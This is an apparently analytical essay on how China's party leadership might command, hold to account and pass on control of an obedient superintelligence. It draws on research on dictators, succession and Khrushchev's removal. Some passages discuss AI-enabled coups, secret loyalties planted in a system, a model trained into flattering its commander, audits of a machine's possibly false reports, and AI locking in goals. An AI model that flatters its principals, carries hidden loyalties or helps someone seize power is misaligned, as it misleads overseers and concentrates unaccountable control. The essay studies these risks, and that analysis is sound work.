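Svolik argues that term limits and regular meetings restrain a dictator only while his allies could credibly revolt if he ignored these rules. By that reasoning, a written limit on a leader's command of a superintelligence would fail, because the superintelligence would remove the threat of revolt. China's legislature adopted a presidential term limit in 1982 and removed it in a single vote in 2018.

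A superintelligence built to refuse to act against members of the Standing Committee without the committee's consent might go on protecting them after they had lost the power to revolt. The party would have to build in this limit while the leader still needed their support, and prevent him from controlling the system's updates. Otherwise he could wait until he was strong enough and have the engineers remove it.

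A general secretary might agree to protections against AI-enabled coups. Forethought argues that even the most powerful leaders have reason to want them from behind a "veil of ignorance", where nobody knows who will end up in control. That reason is weaker for a general secretary who chairs the military commission and sets the agenda, because he can expect to end up in control himself.

On the earlier numbers, he keeps 46 if he goes on sharing power. If he tries for sole command, he keeps 98.2 if his colleagues don't stop him and nothing if they do. Trying is therefore the better choice unless the chance that they will stop him is above about 53 per cent. If he also feared prison or death, a smaller chance might deter him. Xi's colleagues did not stop the removal of the presidential term limit or of five members of the military commission, so he would have little reason to think the chance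 was that high.

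## Accountability and the information it needs

A general secretary might have to answer to his colleagues for what he does even if they are unlikely to stop him. Accountability here means that other people can demand an account of a commander's conduct, judge it, and punish him if they find it unacceptable. A committee that can only demand an account cannot act on what it hears, but it needs that account to know what it would be punishing him for.

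Suppose a general secretary orders a superintelligence to cut off communications in a rebellious province, and patients die because hospitals can't reach their suppliers. His colleagues would need to find out what he ordered and what the system had told him beforehand. They would also need to be able to reprimand or remove him if they judged the order unreasonable. Punishing the system would achieve nothing, because it followed his order.

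### The line to the congress

China's party constitution provides all three powers on paper. The Politburo must report on its work to full meetings of the Central Committee, which reports in turn to the party congress. The Central Committee can expel any of its members, including the general secretary, by a two-thirds vote. But the general secretary also presents the Central Committee's report to the congress, and Thornton found that the leadership settles the congress's resolutions in advance.

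The party's investigators belong to the Central Commission for Discipline Inspection, which the congress elects and the Central Committee leads. The party's 2016 regulations on internal supervision allow a member of the Central Committee to submit a signed complaint about a Politburo member to the Politburo Standing Committee or the discipline commission's leaders. The general secretary sits on the Politburo, so the rule covers him. But he also convenes the Standing Committee, and the head of the discipline commission is one of its seven members. An investigator could hardly pursue the complaint without the consent of the leadership it concerned.

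The Chinese Communist Party has removed general secretaries before. Hu Yaobang lost the post in 1987 and Zhao Ziyang in 1989, and Zhao spoke in his own defence before the Central Committee voted. Deng Xiaoping had already turned against both of them. In practice they answered to Deng, although he did not hold their post and by 1989 had no seat on the Central Committee. Xi Jinping, the current general secretary, does not answer to a more senior figure in this way.

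### October 1964

The Soviet party's removal of Khrushchev is the clearest example of a party holding a sitting leader to account. In October 1964 he was on holiday by the Black Sea when Leonid Brezhnev, his deputy in the party, telephoned and asked him to return for a meeting about agriculture. When the Presidium met on 13 October, its members criticised him one after another. They blamed him for poor harvests, constant reorganisations and the risks he had taken over Berlin and Cuba. They also complained that he made decisions without them and insulted anyone who objected.

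Khrushchev gave in the next day and agreed to retire, officially because of his age and health. That evening the Central Committee heard Suslov read the charges and accepted the resignation without debate. It also resolved that nobody should again be both party leader and premier. Khrushchev kept a pension and a house in the country.

The plot to remove Khrushchev succeeded partly because Brezhnev and his allies had spent months sounding out members of the Central Committee. Many of them were regional party secretaries, whom Khrushchev had angered in 1962 by splitting their committees into industrial and agricultural halves. Vladimir Semichastny, the head of the KGB, had joined the plot, and the defence minister did not defend Khrushchev. Losing a power struggle had also become less dangerous. After defeating Molotov and Malenkov in 1957, Khrushchev had sent Molotov to Mongolia as ambassador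 and put Malenkov in charge of a power station, whereas Stalin would have had them shot. According to William Taubman's biography *Khrushchev* (2003), Khrushchev told Mikoyan after his fall that nobody could have suggested retirement to Stalin, and that his own contribution was ending that fear.

Khrushchev's removal was also a conspiracy, and the Central Committee's judgement was largely a formality because the plotters had already settled the result. Even so, he had to listen to his colleagues in the leadership make a detailed case against his record, and he lost his office because of that record. Beria received no comparable hearing in 1953.

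The plot depended on Khrushchev not knowing about it. In September a former bodyguard had warned Khrushchev's son Sergei, and before going on holiday Khrushchev asked Mikoyan to look into it. An obedient superintelligence in the KGB's place would probably have warned him months earlier. A leader's colleagues need to know what he has done and need some privacy to discuss it, and a superintelligence under his sole command could deprive them of both.

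### Who pays for a lost war

A lost war is a useful test of accountability because a leader can't easily hide it. In *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014), the political scientist Jessica Weeks examined what happens to dictators who lose wars. Reiter, Downes and colleagues debate the book's findings with her in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 7* (2016). Weeks classified dictatorships by whether other members of the elite could remove the leader, and by whether the people who mattered were civilians or soldiers. The table shows her four types and the number of country-years (one country in one year) for each in her data for 1945 to 2000.

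| Type | Who could remove the leader | Country-years | Record compared with democracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Civilian elites | 627 | Starts disputes about as often; as likely to win wars |
| Junta | Military officers | 294 | Starts more disputes; no clear difference in winning wars |
| Boss (civilian leader) | Nobody, in normal conditions | 548 | Starts more disputes; more likely to lose wars |
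| Strongman (military leader) | Nobody, in normal conditions | 584 | Starts more disputes; more likely to lose wars |

Weeks studied how conflicts start by comparing ordered pairs of countries year by year, so China's conduct towards Vietnam in 1979 would be one observation and Vietnam's towards China another. To study the outcomes of wars, she extended the data back to the interwar years. She also wrote case studies, including one of the Soviet Union under Khrushchev.

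She found that Bosses and Strongmen were far more likely than other leaders to stay in office after a defeat. Leaders of Machines and Juntas lost office after a defeat about as often as elected leaders did. Saddam Hussein, whom she classifies as a Boss, ruled Iraq for another 12 years after his army was driven out of Kuwait in 1991. General Leopoldo Galtieri, who led Argentina's junta, lost power within days of losing the Falklands in 1982.

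Later work narrowed the finding by taking blame into account. In *The Decider's Dilemma* (2011), Croco counts a leader as culpable if he was in office when the war began, or if he took over during it and had political ties to a culpable predecessor. In *War outcomes and leader tenure* (2016), Croco and Weeks found that a war's outcome affected a dictator's time in office if he was culpable and his colleagues could easily remove him. If they could not, the outcome made no difference, even if he was culpable.

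In Weeks's terms, a party that lost the power to remove its leader would turn from a Machine into a Boss regime. She generally classifies China after 1976 as a Machine. Reiter inferred from this in 2016 that China was unlikely to start dangerous disputes over Taiwan or the South China Sea. Since then, the removal of China's presidential term limit and the recent purges have made the classification harder to defend.

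Alex Weisiger, one of the reviewers, pointed out that 387 of the 627 Machine country-years came from communist states, whose leaders might have been cautious because they believed history was on their side, not because they feared their colleagues. His preliminary check suggested otherwise, because the result came mainly from non-communist Machines such as Mexico and Tanzania. That helps Weeks's general theory, but it leaves less evidence that communist elites in particular restrain their leaders. Weisiger also noted that the data left 1,446 country-years of stable autocracy outside the four types, including those of Iran and the Gulf monarchies, and that some of these might belong with the Machines. The results for Juntas rest on only eight wars, four of them fought by Japan.

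Alexander Downes objected that civilian leaders might also fear their soldiers. In Japan after 1889, the army or navy could bring down a civilian government by withdrawing its minister, so a prime minister could lose office for opposing a war. Weeks replied that she would classify a regime as a Junta if the people who could remove the leader were mostly officers, even if a civilian led it. If an obedient superintelligence replaced the army, no officers would be left to push a leader into a war or remove him for losing one.

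Hein Goemans argued that the threat of punishment can cause a war. Suppose a general secretary believes his colleagues are 80 per cent likely to remove him, and he could start a war that he has a 40 per cent chance of winning. If he would keep his office by winning and lose it otherwise, the war reduces his chance of removal from 80 to 60 per cent, even though his country will probably be defeated.

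Such a gamble is more tempting if removal is likely to mean prison or exile. Goemans counted 121 South American leaders who lost office between 1945 and 1982. About 10 per cent of those who left by regular means were punished afterwards, compared with 76 per cent of those who left irregularly. He thought Galtieri feared that a fellow member of the junta would remove him this way. Weeks answered that Galtieri and his colleagues had favoured the invasion before they took power, and that she had found no evidence that Galtieri thought it hopeless. In general, though, a party that lets its failed leaders retire safely gives them less reason to gamble.

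Colleagues who could remove a culpable leader might still protect him. Sudduth (2020), in *Leader culpability and coups during civil war*, expects members of a ruling coalition to hesitate to remove the leader when a war is going badly, because they share the blame for starting it. Middle- and low-ranking officers, who do the fighting, have a stronger motive to act. A Standing Committee that had voted to give the general secretary sole command of a superintelligence would similarly share the blame for the results. If the superintelligence had replaced the middle-ranking officers, the people with the most reason to object would no longer be in place.

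### Why bad news does not reach the top

Holding a leader to account takes information, and even rulers have trouble getting it when people fear them. Suppose that 70 of a brigade's 100 armoured vehicles work. If the commander reports 70, inspectors may ask what went wrong but leave rivals who reported 90 alone. A war will probably not expose a false figure this year, so he exaggerates a little and reports 80. His superior, who has already promised improvement, adds a little more and reports 85 per cent for the whole division. The next headquarters rounds this up to 90.

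A purge makes honesty riskier, because an officer who has watched his superiors disappear can't tell whether a frank report will be taken as candour or as a confession of failure. If he exaggerates, the worst consequences may come years later, when someone else has his job.

In 1958 Chinese officials competed to report record harvests, and the Communist Party announced a grain crop of 375 million tonnes. The government later revised the figure to about 200 million. The state collected grain on the basis of the inflated reports, which worsened a famine that killed tens of millions of people. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote to Mao about the failures of the Great Leap Forward. Mao dismissed him, which gave officials even less reason to report the truth.

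The recent removals of senior officers may have created similar incentives. Lim cites an estimate that barely a fifth of the army's key leadership posts have permanent holders, while nearly half have interim ones. An acting commander who hopes to keep his job has an extra reason not to report bad news. The CMC is evidently aware of some of this, since it warned against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results" in its disciplinary regulations of late 2025.

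Lim summarises three analysts who disagree about how long the damage will last. Rob Pierce expects scripted exercises and inflated reports of readiness, and Christopher Nye thinks that officers have already stopped passing on honest assessments. Joel Wuthnow considers the disruption temporary. He worries more about the late 2020s, when the army may have better-qualified commanders who lack the standing to contradict Xi if he is too confident about a war.

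### What the army newspaper leaves out

Party leaders who distrust their officers might rely on AI instead. Lim takes this idea from Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul, who studied thousands of Chinese military procurement requests. They suggested in March 2026 that the leadership might use AI to compensate for a weak and inexperienced officer corps.

Lim examined whether the army's newspaper, PLA Daily, endorsed the idea. He collected more than 145,000 articles published between January 2018 and June 2026, and selected about 57,000 that dealt with AI, command or party control. The number of articles explicitly asserting that the human commander has the final say over AI-enabled operations rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. The usual reason given was that only a human can bear responsibility for war. Articles that made the case in operational terms outnumbered those that mentioned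 party control by well over 20 to one.

The increase largely reflects wider coverage of AI. The number of articles mentioning AI grew from 967 to 2,513, and the number linking AI to command roughly tripled. The reassurance about human commanders became only slightly more common as a share of the articles linking AI to command. The figures show that the newspaper has kept to this position as its interest in AI has grown, but they are weaker evidence that it has become more anxious about the issue.

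Lim also found about 340 articles on the quality of the data that AI learns from, with the yearly total rising from nine in 2018 to 77 in 2025. One concern is that a model trained on skewed data might direct fire at secondary targets. Another 50 to 70 articles a year deal with false reporting by units. But Lim found no article in either group pointing out that officers frightened by a purge may file false reports and that the army's AI would then learn from those reports.

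Lim found the articles by searching their full text for combinations of Chinese keywords and nearby phrases. Neither people nor software classified the articles by meaning, so the counts measure how often the newspaper used certain language. The search could have missed articles that made the connection in veiled terms. Lim tried several wordings to reduce this risk, and found only articles on civilian statistical fraud, deliberate manipulation by an enemy or technical faults.

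Readers also can't learn from the newspaper what officers privately think. Its editors check that articles agree with military and party positions, according to the introduction to *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*. Lim offers two explanations for the silence and doesn't choose between them. Officers may not have noticed the problem, or they may see it clearly but be unable to publish it, because the argument would lead back to Xi's own purges. The second seems more likely, because the CMC's regulations already condemn fabricated training results and the newspaper has already published explanations of what bad data do to a model.

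Lim argues that an army can't use its press to work on a problem it can't name there. The army might still work on the problem elsewhere, since Chinese officials also circulate reports that the public never sees. But the people who write them depend on the same superiors for their careers.

PLA Daily has discussed a related danger, AI models that alter facts to suit their users, in an article that Liu describes in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*. The article warned that such a model could distort its assessments and ignore alternatives, confirming a choice the commander had already made. It attributed this to how developers train the models, including their use of human feedback. A fearful subordinate would produce much the same report as a flattering model, but the newspaper has discussed only the model as a cause of distorted AI advice.

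### Would a superintelligence see more clearly?

In *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), the political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argue that AI could make autocrats more ignorant. Democracies have elections and a critical press to expose their mistakes, though these often work badly. An autocrat has fewer ways to discover his mistakes, and may treat an AI's output as an objective substitute for such checks. If the AI was trained on data his own officials produced, it will repeat their assumptions to him as if they were findings. He acts on them, officials report that the policy worked, and those reports become new training data.

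Eddie Yang tested part of this argument in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, using data on censorship in China. People who fear punishment avoid saying what they think, so their messages contain less information for a model to learn from. Yang found that the more censorship and repression there had been, the less accurately AI identified material to censor. Its performance fell further in crises, when people began to speak more openly. More data of the same kind did not easily solve the problem, but data from freer societies helped.

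A superintelligence could avoid many false reports by observing things directly. Lim accepts that systems trained mainly on sensor data, such as those that track submarines, are much less exposed to the problem. In the brigade's case, a superintelligence could count vehicles in satellite images and compare the total with fuel use, orders for spare parts and engine data. To deceive it, the commander would have to falsify all of these consistently. A superintelligence could also adjust for people lying under pressure, which the systems Yang tested could not do.

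Direct observation should therefore work well for ammunition stocks, troop movements and harvests. It helps less with predicting what people would do in situations that have not yet occurred, such as whether soldiers would fire on a crowd or whether the people of Taiwan would keep resisting after an invasion. A superintelligence might look for answers in private messages, but people who knew it was reading them would write with that in mind, so its evidence would become less reliable as its surveillance expanded.

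The commander might also teach the system to mislead him. Obedience guarantees candour only if he asks for candour and means it. If he sends back unwelcome assessments for revision, and the engineers use his reactions to train the next version, the system will learn which conclusions he accepts. It could end up telling him what he wants to hear, like the flattering officials he wanted it to replace, and it would be far more persuasive than they were.

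Even if direct observation worked perfectly and showed the commander the true state of every brigade, his colleagues would still know only what he chose to show them. They could not judge his decisions without learning what he had known when he made them.

### One person to mislead

In *Nexus* (2024), the historian Yuval Noah Harari describes a different weakness. To take control of an autocracy, a machine would need to manipulate only the autocrat, whereas it would have to manipulate many people where many institutions share power. Harari compares the autocrat to the Roman emperor Tiberius, who withdrew to the island of Capri and left Sejanus, the commander of his guard, to control what information reached him.

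Harari also imagines a leader whose security algorithm wakes him at four in the morning. It reports that the defence minister is about to kill him and asks for permission to strike first. If the leader trusts the algorithm, it can make him do anything, but if he distrusts it and the warning is true, he dies. He has no time to check the warning and can't safely ask the minister.

An obedient superintelligence would not invent a plot for purposes of its own. Harari's argument still applies to people who can influence the system, since Sejanus, his example, was human. Someone who had planted a secret loyalty in the system, or who controlled the data it received, would need to deceive only one reader.

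Collective leadership offers some protection against false warnings if its members judge for themselves, but the number of people who vote on an order matters less than the number of separate sources they rely on. Suppose a false warning has a 30 per cent chance of deceiving any one leader, and an order to strike needs four votes out of seven. If the seven judge independently, the chance of deceiving a majority is about 13 per cent. If all seven rely only on the same summary from the same system, they may be deceived together, and the chance could be nearly 30 per cent.

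### Who could check what the machine reports

In China's ruling party, the leader's own staff know the most about what reaches him. The Central Committee's General Office handles the top leaders' papers and security. Its officials could notice that a report had changed on its way from the superintelligence to the leader, but they work for him and are also best placed to change it. The other members of the Standing Committee outrank these officials but see less of what reaches him. They would need to be able to question the superintelligence themselves, without him seeing what they asked, and compare its answers with those it had given him.

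Inspectors could test some of the machine's reports by visiting the sites described. If one in ten of its descriptions of military depots were false, a team visiting 30 randomly chosen depots would have about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one error. The inspectors would have to choose the depots themselves and keep the list secret from the machine and from the officers who ran the depots. They would also need someone to report to. Under the present chain of command, the army's own inspectors answer to the CMC, so their findings would go to Xi.

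That would help the leader discover whether the machine was misleading him, but it would not help others discover whether he had ignored a true warning. For that, the party would need a record that he could not alter of what he asked, what the machine answered and what he then ordered. Without one, a leader whose war had failed could claim that the machine had misinformed him, and nobody could show otherwise. It would then be hard to apply to him PLA Daily's rule that only a human commander can bear responsibility.

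The Central Commission for Discipline Inspection would be the most natural body to keep that record, because it already investigates senior officials and the party congress elects it. It would need engineers who can read the record and the right to report its findings directly to a full meeting of the Central Committee. Its head would also need protection from dismissal by the general secretary. As the party works today, Xi would have to agree to all of this.

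## How command passes to a successor

Even a leader whom nobody can remove will eventually die or become too ill to rule, and someone else will then claim the right to command the superintelligence. Autocracies often handle succession badly. *In the Shadows of Great Men*, by Junyan Jiang, Tianyang Xi and Haojun Xie, counts 472 changes of leader in authoritarian regimes between 1950 and 2019. The leader died in office in 207 cases, was forced out in 84, and gave up power by consent while still alive in only 181.

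### The crown-prince problem

If a leader names an heir, ambitious officials start doing the heir favours, because they expect him to hand out posts one day. The heir may then become strong enough to take power before the leader dies. The political scientist John Herz called this the crown-prince problem in 1952. A leader who names nobody has no such rival, but his allies can't tell who will reward them after his death. They prepare for a fight, and one of them may strike first. Kokkonen and Sundell call this the coordination problem in *Delivering Stability* (2014).

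The economist Gordon Tullock argued in 1987 that primogeniture, under which the eldest son inherits, eases both problems. Everyone knows who the heir is, and he is young enough to wait. Suppose a leader of 73 will live to 83, and any successor could rule until he was 80. An heir of 64 would rule for 16 years if he seized power now and six if he waited. An heir of 50 would rule for 30 years or 20. Each would lose ten years by waiting, which is well over half of the older heir's time in power but only a third of the younger one's.

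Kokkonen and Sundell tested Tullock's argument on 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800.

| Succession rule | Monarchs | Share whom domestic rivals deposed | Average reign | Average age gap to successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primogeniture | 451 | 16% | 21.6 years | 22.3 years |
| Election, mostly by the elite | 386 | 49% | 12.4 years | 15.3 years |
| Seniority (the next brother inherits) | 124 | 57% | 9.1 years | 9.6 years |

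Dynasties that were already secure may have found primogeniture easier to adopt. To reduce this problem, Kokkonen and Sundell also compared periods within the same country. A ruler's risk of being deposed was still about two-thirds lower under primogeniture than under election. Under seniority, the risk was more than twice as high as under election, so a ruler seems to be safer with no clear heir than with one of about his own age.

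*Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe* covers 28 states over 800 years and finds that a monarch's natural death substantially raised the risk of civil war, though primogeniture reduced it. The Lowy Institute's *After Xi* cites the Harvard scholar Wang Yuhua, who found that about half of 282 Chinese emperors were murdered, overthrown, or forced to abdicate or commit suicide. Fewer than half had designated a successor.

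Few modern dictatorships pass power from father to son, although North Korea's has done so twice. Meng (2017), in *Autocratic Constitutions and Leadership Succession in Dictatorial Regimes*, found that having a ruling party did not strongly predict a peaceful succession, and that written rules mattered more. In 47 African countries between 1960 and 2005, regimes were more likely to go through several successions if their constitutions set out a procedure for succession and their leaders had named a clear successor. Meng (2021), in *Winning the Game of Thrones*, adds that such rules work particularly well when they name the vice-president, because he already has resources that deter other factions from challenging him. Naming someone without a power base does not work.

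By Herz's reasoning, an heir with his own resources should be the most dangerous kind. *The Prince—or Better No Prince* (2017) offers a way to reconcile the two views. In its model, an heir threatens the ruler but also protects him against other challengers, and either effect can be larger. *Countering Coups* adds that succession rules give some ambitious members of the elite more to gain by waiting than by plotting.

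Rulers may also name heirs because the risk of a coup is already low. Sharman finds in a working paper that autocrats are more likely to have a vice-president when that risk is low. In an undergraduate thesis, Lee calculates that authoritarian regimes had formal successors only about 21 per cent of the time between 1966 and 2023. If heirs reliably made rulers safer, more rulers would presumably name them.

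Of China's top posts, only the weakest, the presidency, has a succession rule of the kind Meng studied. Under the state constitution, the vice-president takes over if the presidency falls vacant. The party constitution has no equivalent rule for the general secretary or the chairman of the Central Military Commission.

### How the chairmanship changed hands

The chairmanship of China's Central Military Commission has often passed separately from the party's top post. Deng Xiaoping gave the chairmanship to Jiang Zemin in November 1989, about five months after Jiang had become general secretary. Jiang handed the party post to Hu Jintao in November 2002 but kept the chairmanship until September 2004.

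Jiang Zemin was reluctant to step down in 2002, and gave way after party veterans with deep networks in the government and the army opposed his staying. A retiring leader has good reason to keep some power, because once he is out of office he cannot make his successor keep a promise to leave his policies, allies and family alone. He can keep a post, place loyal people around the successor, or choose the successor's own heir, as Deng tried to do.

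Junyan Jiang and colleagues tested whether retired leaders restrain their successors. They estimated a leader's power from how often publications in Google Books mention him, compared with other living politicians in his country. They compared the same leader before and after an influential predecessor died. While the predecessor was alive, the leader's power was lower by about 17 per cent of a standard deviation in the short run and 24 per cent in the long run. Predecessors restrained leaders mainly by limiting their freedom to appoint and dismiss senior officials and officers. Mentions in books measure fame as well as power, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

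In November 2012 Hu Jintao handed Xi Jinping the posts of party general secretary and chairman of the Central Military Commission at the same time. Xi had already been part of the military command since 2010, as a vice-chairman of the commission. Junyan Jiang and colleagues attribute Xi's quick consolidation of power mainly to Hu's political weakness.

When a second civilian joins the commission, he is normally the next leader, according to Hindustan Times' *China's leadership is about to be shaken up*. Xi is still its only civilian, which suggests that he doesn't plan to step down at the 2027 congress. He will be 79 at the following congress, in 2032. El Espectador's *Las sillas vacías en China* cites Asia Society analysts who think that delaying the choice of an heir preserves Xi's authority, and that naming one would empower a subordinate whose decisions he could not fully control or predict.

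The same article reports that the China scholar Xulio Ríos considers Ding Xuexiang, a 64-year-old vice-premier on the Standing Committee, worth watching but sees no conclusive sign that Xi has chosen him. Fakti.bg's *Xi Jinping knows what kind of successor he is looking for* summarises an article by the writer Deng Yuwen, who looks instead to officials born in the 1970s, who are becoming governors and ministers. Deng doubts that a recognised heir will emerge before the congress. By Tullock's reasoning, Xi would be safer with an heir from this younger group than with one of Ding's age.

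### Four ways to hand over a superintelligence

An obedient superintelligence would make it safer for a leader to name an heir. Officials who sided with the heir would give him little force, because the superintelligence would still obey the leader. But the leader would also have less reason to name anyone. Leaders reassure their allies about the future because they need their loyalty in old age, and a leader with a superintelligence might not need it. He could leave the succession to be fought over after his death, when the winner would gain control of the superintelligence, which is far more powerful than an army.

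The superintelligence would need a transfer rule to determine who takes command when the current commander dies, retires or loses his post. Command could pass to whoever holds a particular office, to someone the leader chooses, or to someone the party elects. The leader could also leave instructions that bind the machine after he has gone. The entries in the table are inferences.

| Transfer rule | Who commands next | Main danger while the leader lives | Position after a sudden death |
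|---|---|---|---|
| Office | Whoever next holds a named post | A retiring leader keeps the post | No commander until someone fills it |
| Personal designation | The person the leader registered | A known heir may not wait | A commander at once, if the leader registered one |
| Party vote | Whoever the party body elects | The leader fills the body with his supporters | No commander until the body meets |
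| Lasting instructions | Successors, within limits the leader set | The leader binds people who had no say | Orders that perhaps nobody can cancel |

The office rule is closest to how the army works today, and it could likewise leave command with someone other than the party leader. If the machine had obeyed the chairman of the military commission, Jiang Zemin would have commanded it until September 2004, and Hu Jintao would have led the party without it until then. Jiang's influence would not have depended on whether officers still respected him.

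Personal designation could avoid the crown-prince problem if the machine kept the heir's name secret. In the 18th century, China's Yongzheng emperor had his heir's name sealed in a box in the Forbidden City. An heir who doesn't know he has been chosen can't gather followers, but he can't prepare for the job either. A hidden heir also doesn't reassure anyone or deter other challengers, and the leader could change his mind repeatedly. *Last step to the throne* presents a model in which conflict between ruler and heir is most likely midway through their relationship, because the heir's power has grown and the ruler still has time to replace him. A fixed order of succession can make conflict more likely by limiting the ruler's choice.

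If the party elects the successor, no one person is guaranteed to gain from the leader's death, and the party can choose someone suited to the circumstances. But the voters need safety and time to decide. A leader who controls appointments can also choose most of the voters years in advance, and if he commands the superintelligence until the vote, he could use it to find out how each of them intends to vote.

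Lasting instructions appeal to a leader who does not trust any successor. Retired leaders today rely on protégés to protect their policies and families, but protégés may die, defect or quarrel. An obedient machine could provide that protection without them.

### One death, two claimants

Suppose a general secretary who also chairs the military commission dies of a stroke during the night without having registered a successor. By dawn, the premier and the head of the party's General Office, both men on the Standing Committee, have each ordered the superintelligence to detain the other. The general secretary's last valid instruction, given a month earlier, was to protect his political line.

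When the leader dies, the superintelligence must first confirm his death, or whoever holds his credentials could keep using them. The head of the General Office might learn of the death hours before the premier does.

Under an office rule, neither claimant commands the machine, because the posts are empty. Under a vote rule, the six surviving members of the Standing Committee could split three against three. The Central Committee could settle the matter, but under the party constitution the Politburo convenes the committee's full meetings, and the general secretary convenes the Politburo. A machine that followed the text literally would wait for the dead general secretary to convene the Politburo. Human colleagues would normally agree on someone else to preside, but here each claimant would object to the other. If the general secretary had registered the premier as his heir, the machine would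 obey the premier at once, and the premier's rival would have to argue that the registration was out of date.

That leaves the instruction to protect the dead man's line. In party language, a "line" is a political programme, but it could also mean his family or the officials he intended as his successors. Even if he clearly meant his programme, both claimants will promise to continue it.

If a leader dies after instructing a superintelligence to follow his programme, and two men claim to succeed him, the machine could obey the one it expects to be more faithful to the programme. It would then choose the country's ruler by guessing at the dead leader's preferences, and even a small difference between its forecasts for the two men would decide who ruled. It could also obey neither man and carry out the programme itself, in which case no living person would command it. Or it could treat the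 instruction as having lapsed and leave the two men to compete for whatever soldiers and police remained.

Letting a commander's instruction lapse when he dies fits the ordinary idea of obedience best, because he can no longer explain or withdraw it. But a leader who wanted to bind his successors would insist that the instruction continue, and would probably have the machine built that way. The definition of an obedient superintelligence does not settle whether the instruction should lapse, because it assumes that there is a commander.

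### Preserving a party's goals

Xi has said that the Soviet Union made a fatal mistake by choosing Mikhail Gorbachev as its leader, according to Deccan Herald's *China Leadership*. If the Soviet party had owned a superintelligence that obeyed the general secretary, Gorbachev could have used it for his reforms. A superintelligence under lasting instructions to preserve the party's monopoly on power would have stopped him from giving up that monopoly in 1990. A leader who fears a successor like Gorbachev therefore has a reason to prefer lasting instructions.

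In *AGI and Lock-in*, written in 2022 and published online by Forethought in 2023, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI could preserve almost any set of goals and build institutions to pursue them for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They argue that this would be feasible but say little about how likely it is. They assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, which is less than a superintelligence. They call a feature of the future locked in if, after some moment, far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely than before.

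A written doctrine cannot answer questions its founders never considered, but a stored AI mind that had learned their views in detail could. Keeping several copies protects it from damage. If each of three copies has a 1 per cent chance of corruption and they fail independently, a majority will be corrupt about three times in 10,000. With five copies, this falls to about once in 100,000.

The institution must also keep acting on the stored goals. An AI system that keeps learning might gradually change its values. To prevent this, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original system for each new kind of decision, or ask many copies with different experiences and follow the majority. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it more likely than not that such methods could almost entirely eliminate this drift, though they cannot rule out every source of it.

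Lastly, the institution must survive its enemies. If it already had unchallenged economic and military dominance, it could build loyal AI systems that far outnumbered any opponents, and watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building a rival.

*AGI and Lock-in* gives the aging and death of leaders as one reason past regimes did not last. It cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. By contrast, an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged. The two findings may be compatible. Many dictators fall to rivals or rebels long before old age, which lowers Sandberg's average, while communist leaders have more often lasted until they were old. If a superintelligence prevented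 coups and revolts, death would be one of the few ways left for a leader to lose power.

AI might also revive the crown-prince problem, in which a named successor has a reason to seize power early, and make it worse. The AI itself would not age, and medical advances might stop humans from ageing. If a leader expected to live indefinitely, even a very young heir could no longer expect to inherit by waiting.

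Later writing on lock-in has connected it more closely with seizures of power. *Here Are The Pathways*, on the web forum LessWrong, lists ways an AI-enabled coup could produce a totalitarian regime: secret loyalties, open loyalties, stronger surveillance, and successfully training AI to serve bad values. It calls the case for this danger convincing but acknowledges that there is little empirical work.

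### Could the lock hold?

Later leaders may want to change policies that earlier leaders tried to preserve. In February 1977, five months after Mao's death, the party's main newspapers called on members to uphold whatever decisions Mao had made and follow whatever instructions he had given. By the end of 1978 the party had in effect abandoned this policy, and Deng's economic reforms followed. A superintelligence bound by Mao's instructions might have prevented those reforms, no matter how many party leaders wanted them.

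Leaders might refuse to build a system that they could not change later. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that almost nobody may want one, but they point out that a group could make its system more stable gradually, first for a few decades and then for centuries, without taking one decisive vote. A party that stopped its next general secretary from ending its monopoly on power could end up preventing every later one from doing so.

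Doctrine also needs interpretation. The Chinese party's constitution requires members to keep up with the times, so a machine that preserved the text exactly would also preserve an instruction to adapt. A stored mind could rule on what the founders would have wanted, but they may never have had an opinion on the question, and copies with different experiences might disagree. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that a very cautious institution could avoid such questions by halting some kinds of philosophical inquiry, or even technological progress. China's party could hardly halt technological progress, since it promises economic development and competes with the United States in technology.

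Rivals abroad are the strongest reason to doubt that one party could lock in its goals alone, because the argument for very long stability depends on one institution being dominant. Kokkonen and Sundell found that primogeniture, a rigid succession rule, at first made monarchs more vulnerable to foreign enemies, perhaps because it produced some inept kings, but became an advantage after two or three centuries. A party facing a foreign superintelligence might not have that long to benefit from stability.

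*AGI and Lock-in* raises the possibility that rival powers could instead agree to build AI systems that enforce a compromise between them. Each power's goals might then survive within its own borders, and later leaders might be unable to leave the agreement, even long after the people who made it had died.

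## Arguments for and against party command, and possible safeguards

Rival powers that enforced such a compromise would also preserve party command wherever it already existed. Whether people should fear that depends on how well a party would command a superintelligence. Chinese officials defend party leadership of today's army and AI industry, and their main arguments also apply to a superintelligence.

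### Unity and the long view

Strengthening party leadership in the armed forces is "key to the long-term stability of the Party and the country", according to China Daily's *Strengthen the Party's Leadership and Organizations in the Military* (2021). The argument for unified command is most persuasive in an emergency. Suppose a superintelligence finds hostile software spreading through the power grid and needs permission to cut off three provinces within ten minutes. A party with one chain of command can answer at once, but if a regulator, a court and three governors all have a say, the software may do its damage before they agree.

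But the party can give one answer only while its leaders agree, and in 1976 and 1989 they did not. Under Xi, it has tried to remedy this by concentrating authority further. *The Transformation of the Chinese People's Liberation Army into a 'World-class Military'*, a study from the German institute SWP, finds that unified party leadership requires extreme centralisation of decisions in the chairman's hands. Defenders could reply that democracies do the same when time is short, since an American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent. That is true, but it shows that a state, like a party, can have a single emergency commander. Most decisions about a superintelligence, such as whom it may monitor, would leave weeks for discussion. At lower levels, the party itself prefers shared command. It considers the pairing of commanders with political officers the army's "greatest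 characteristic and advantage", according to The Strategist's *How China commands its 'people's army'*.

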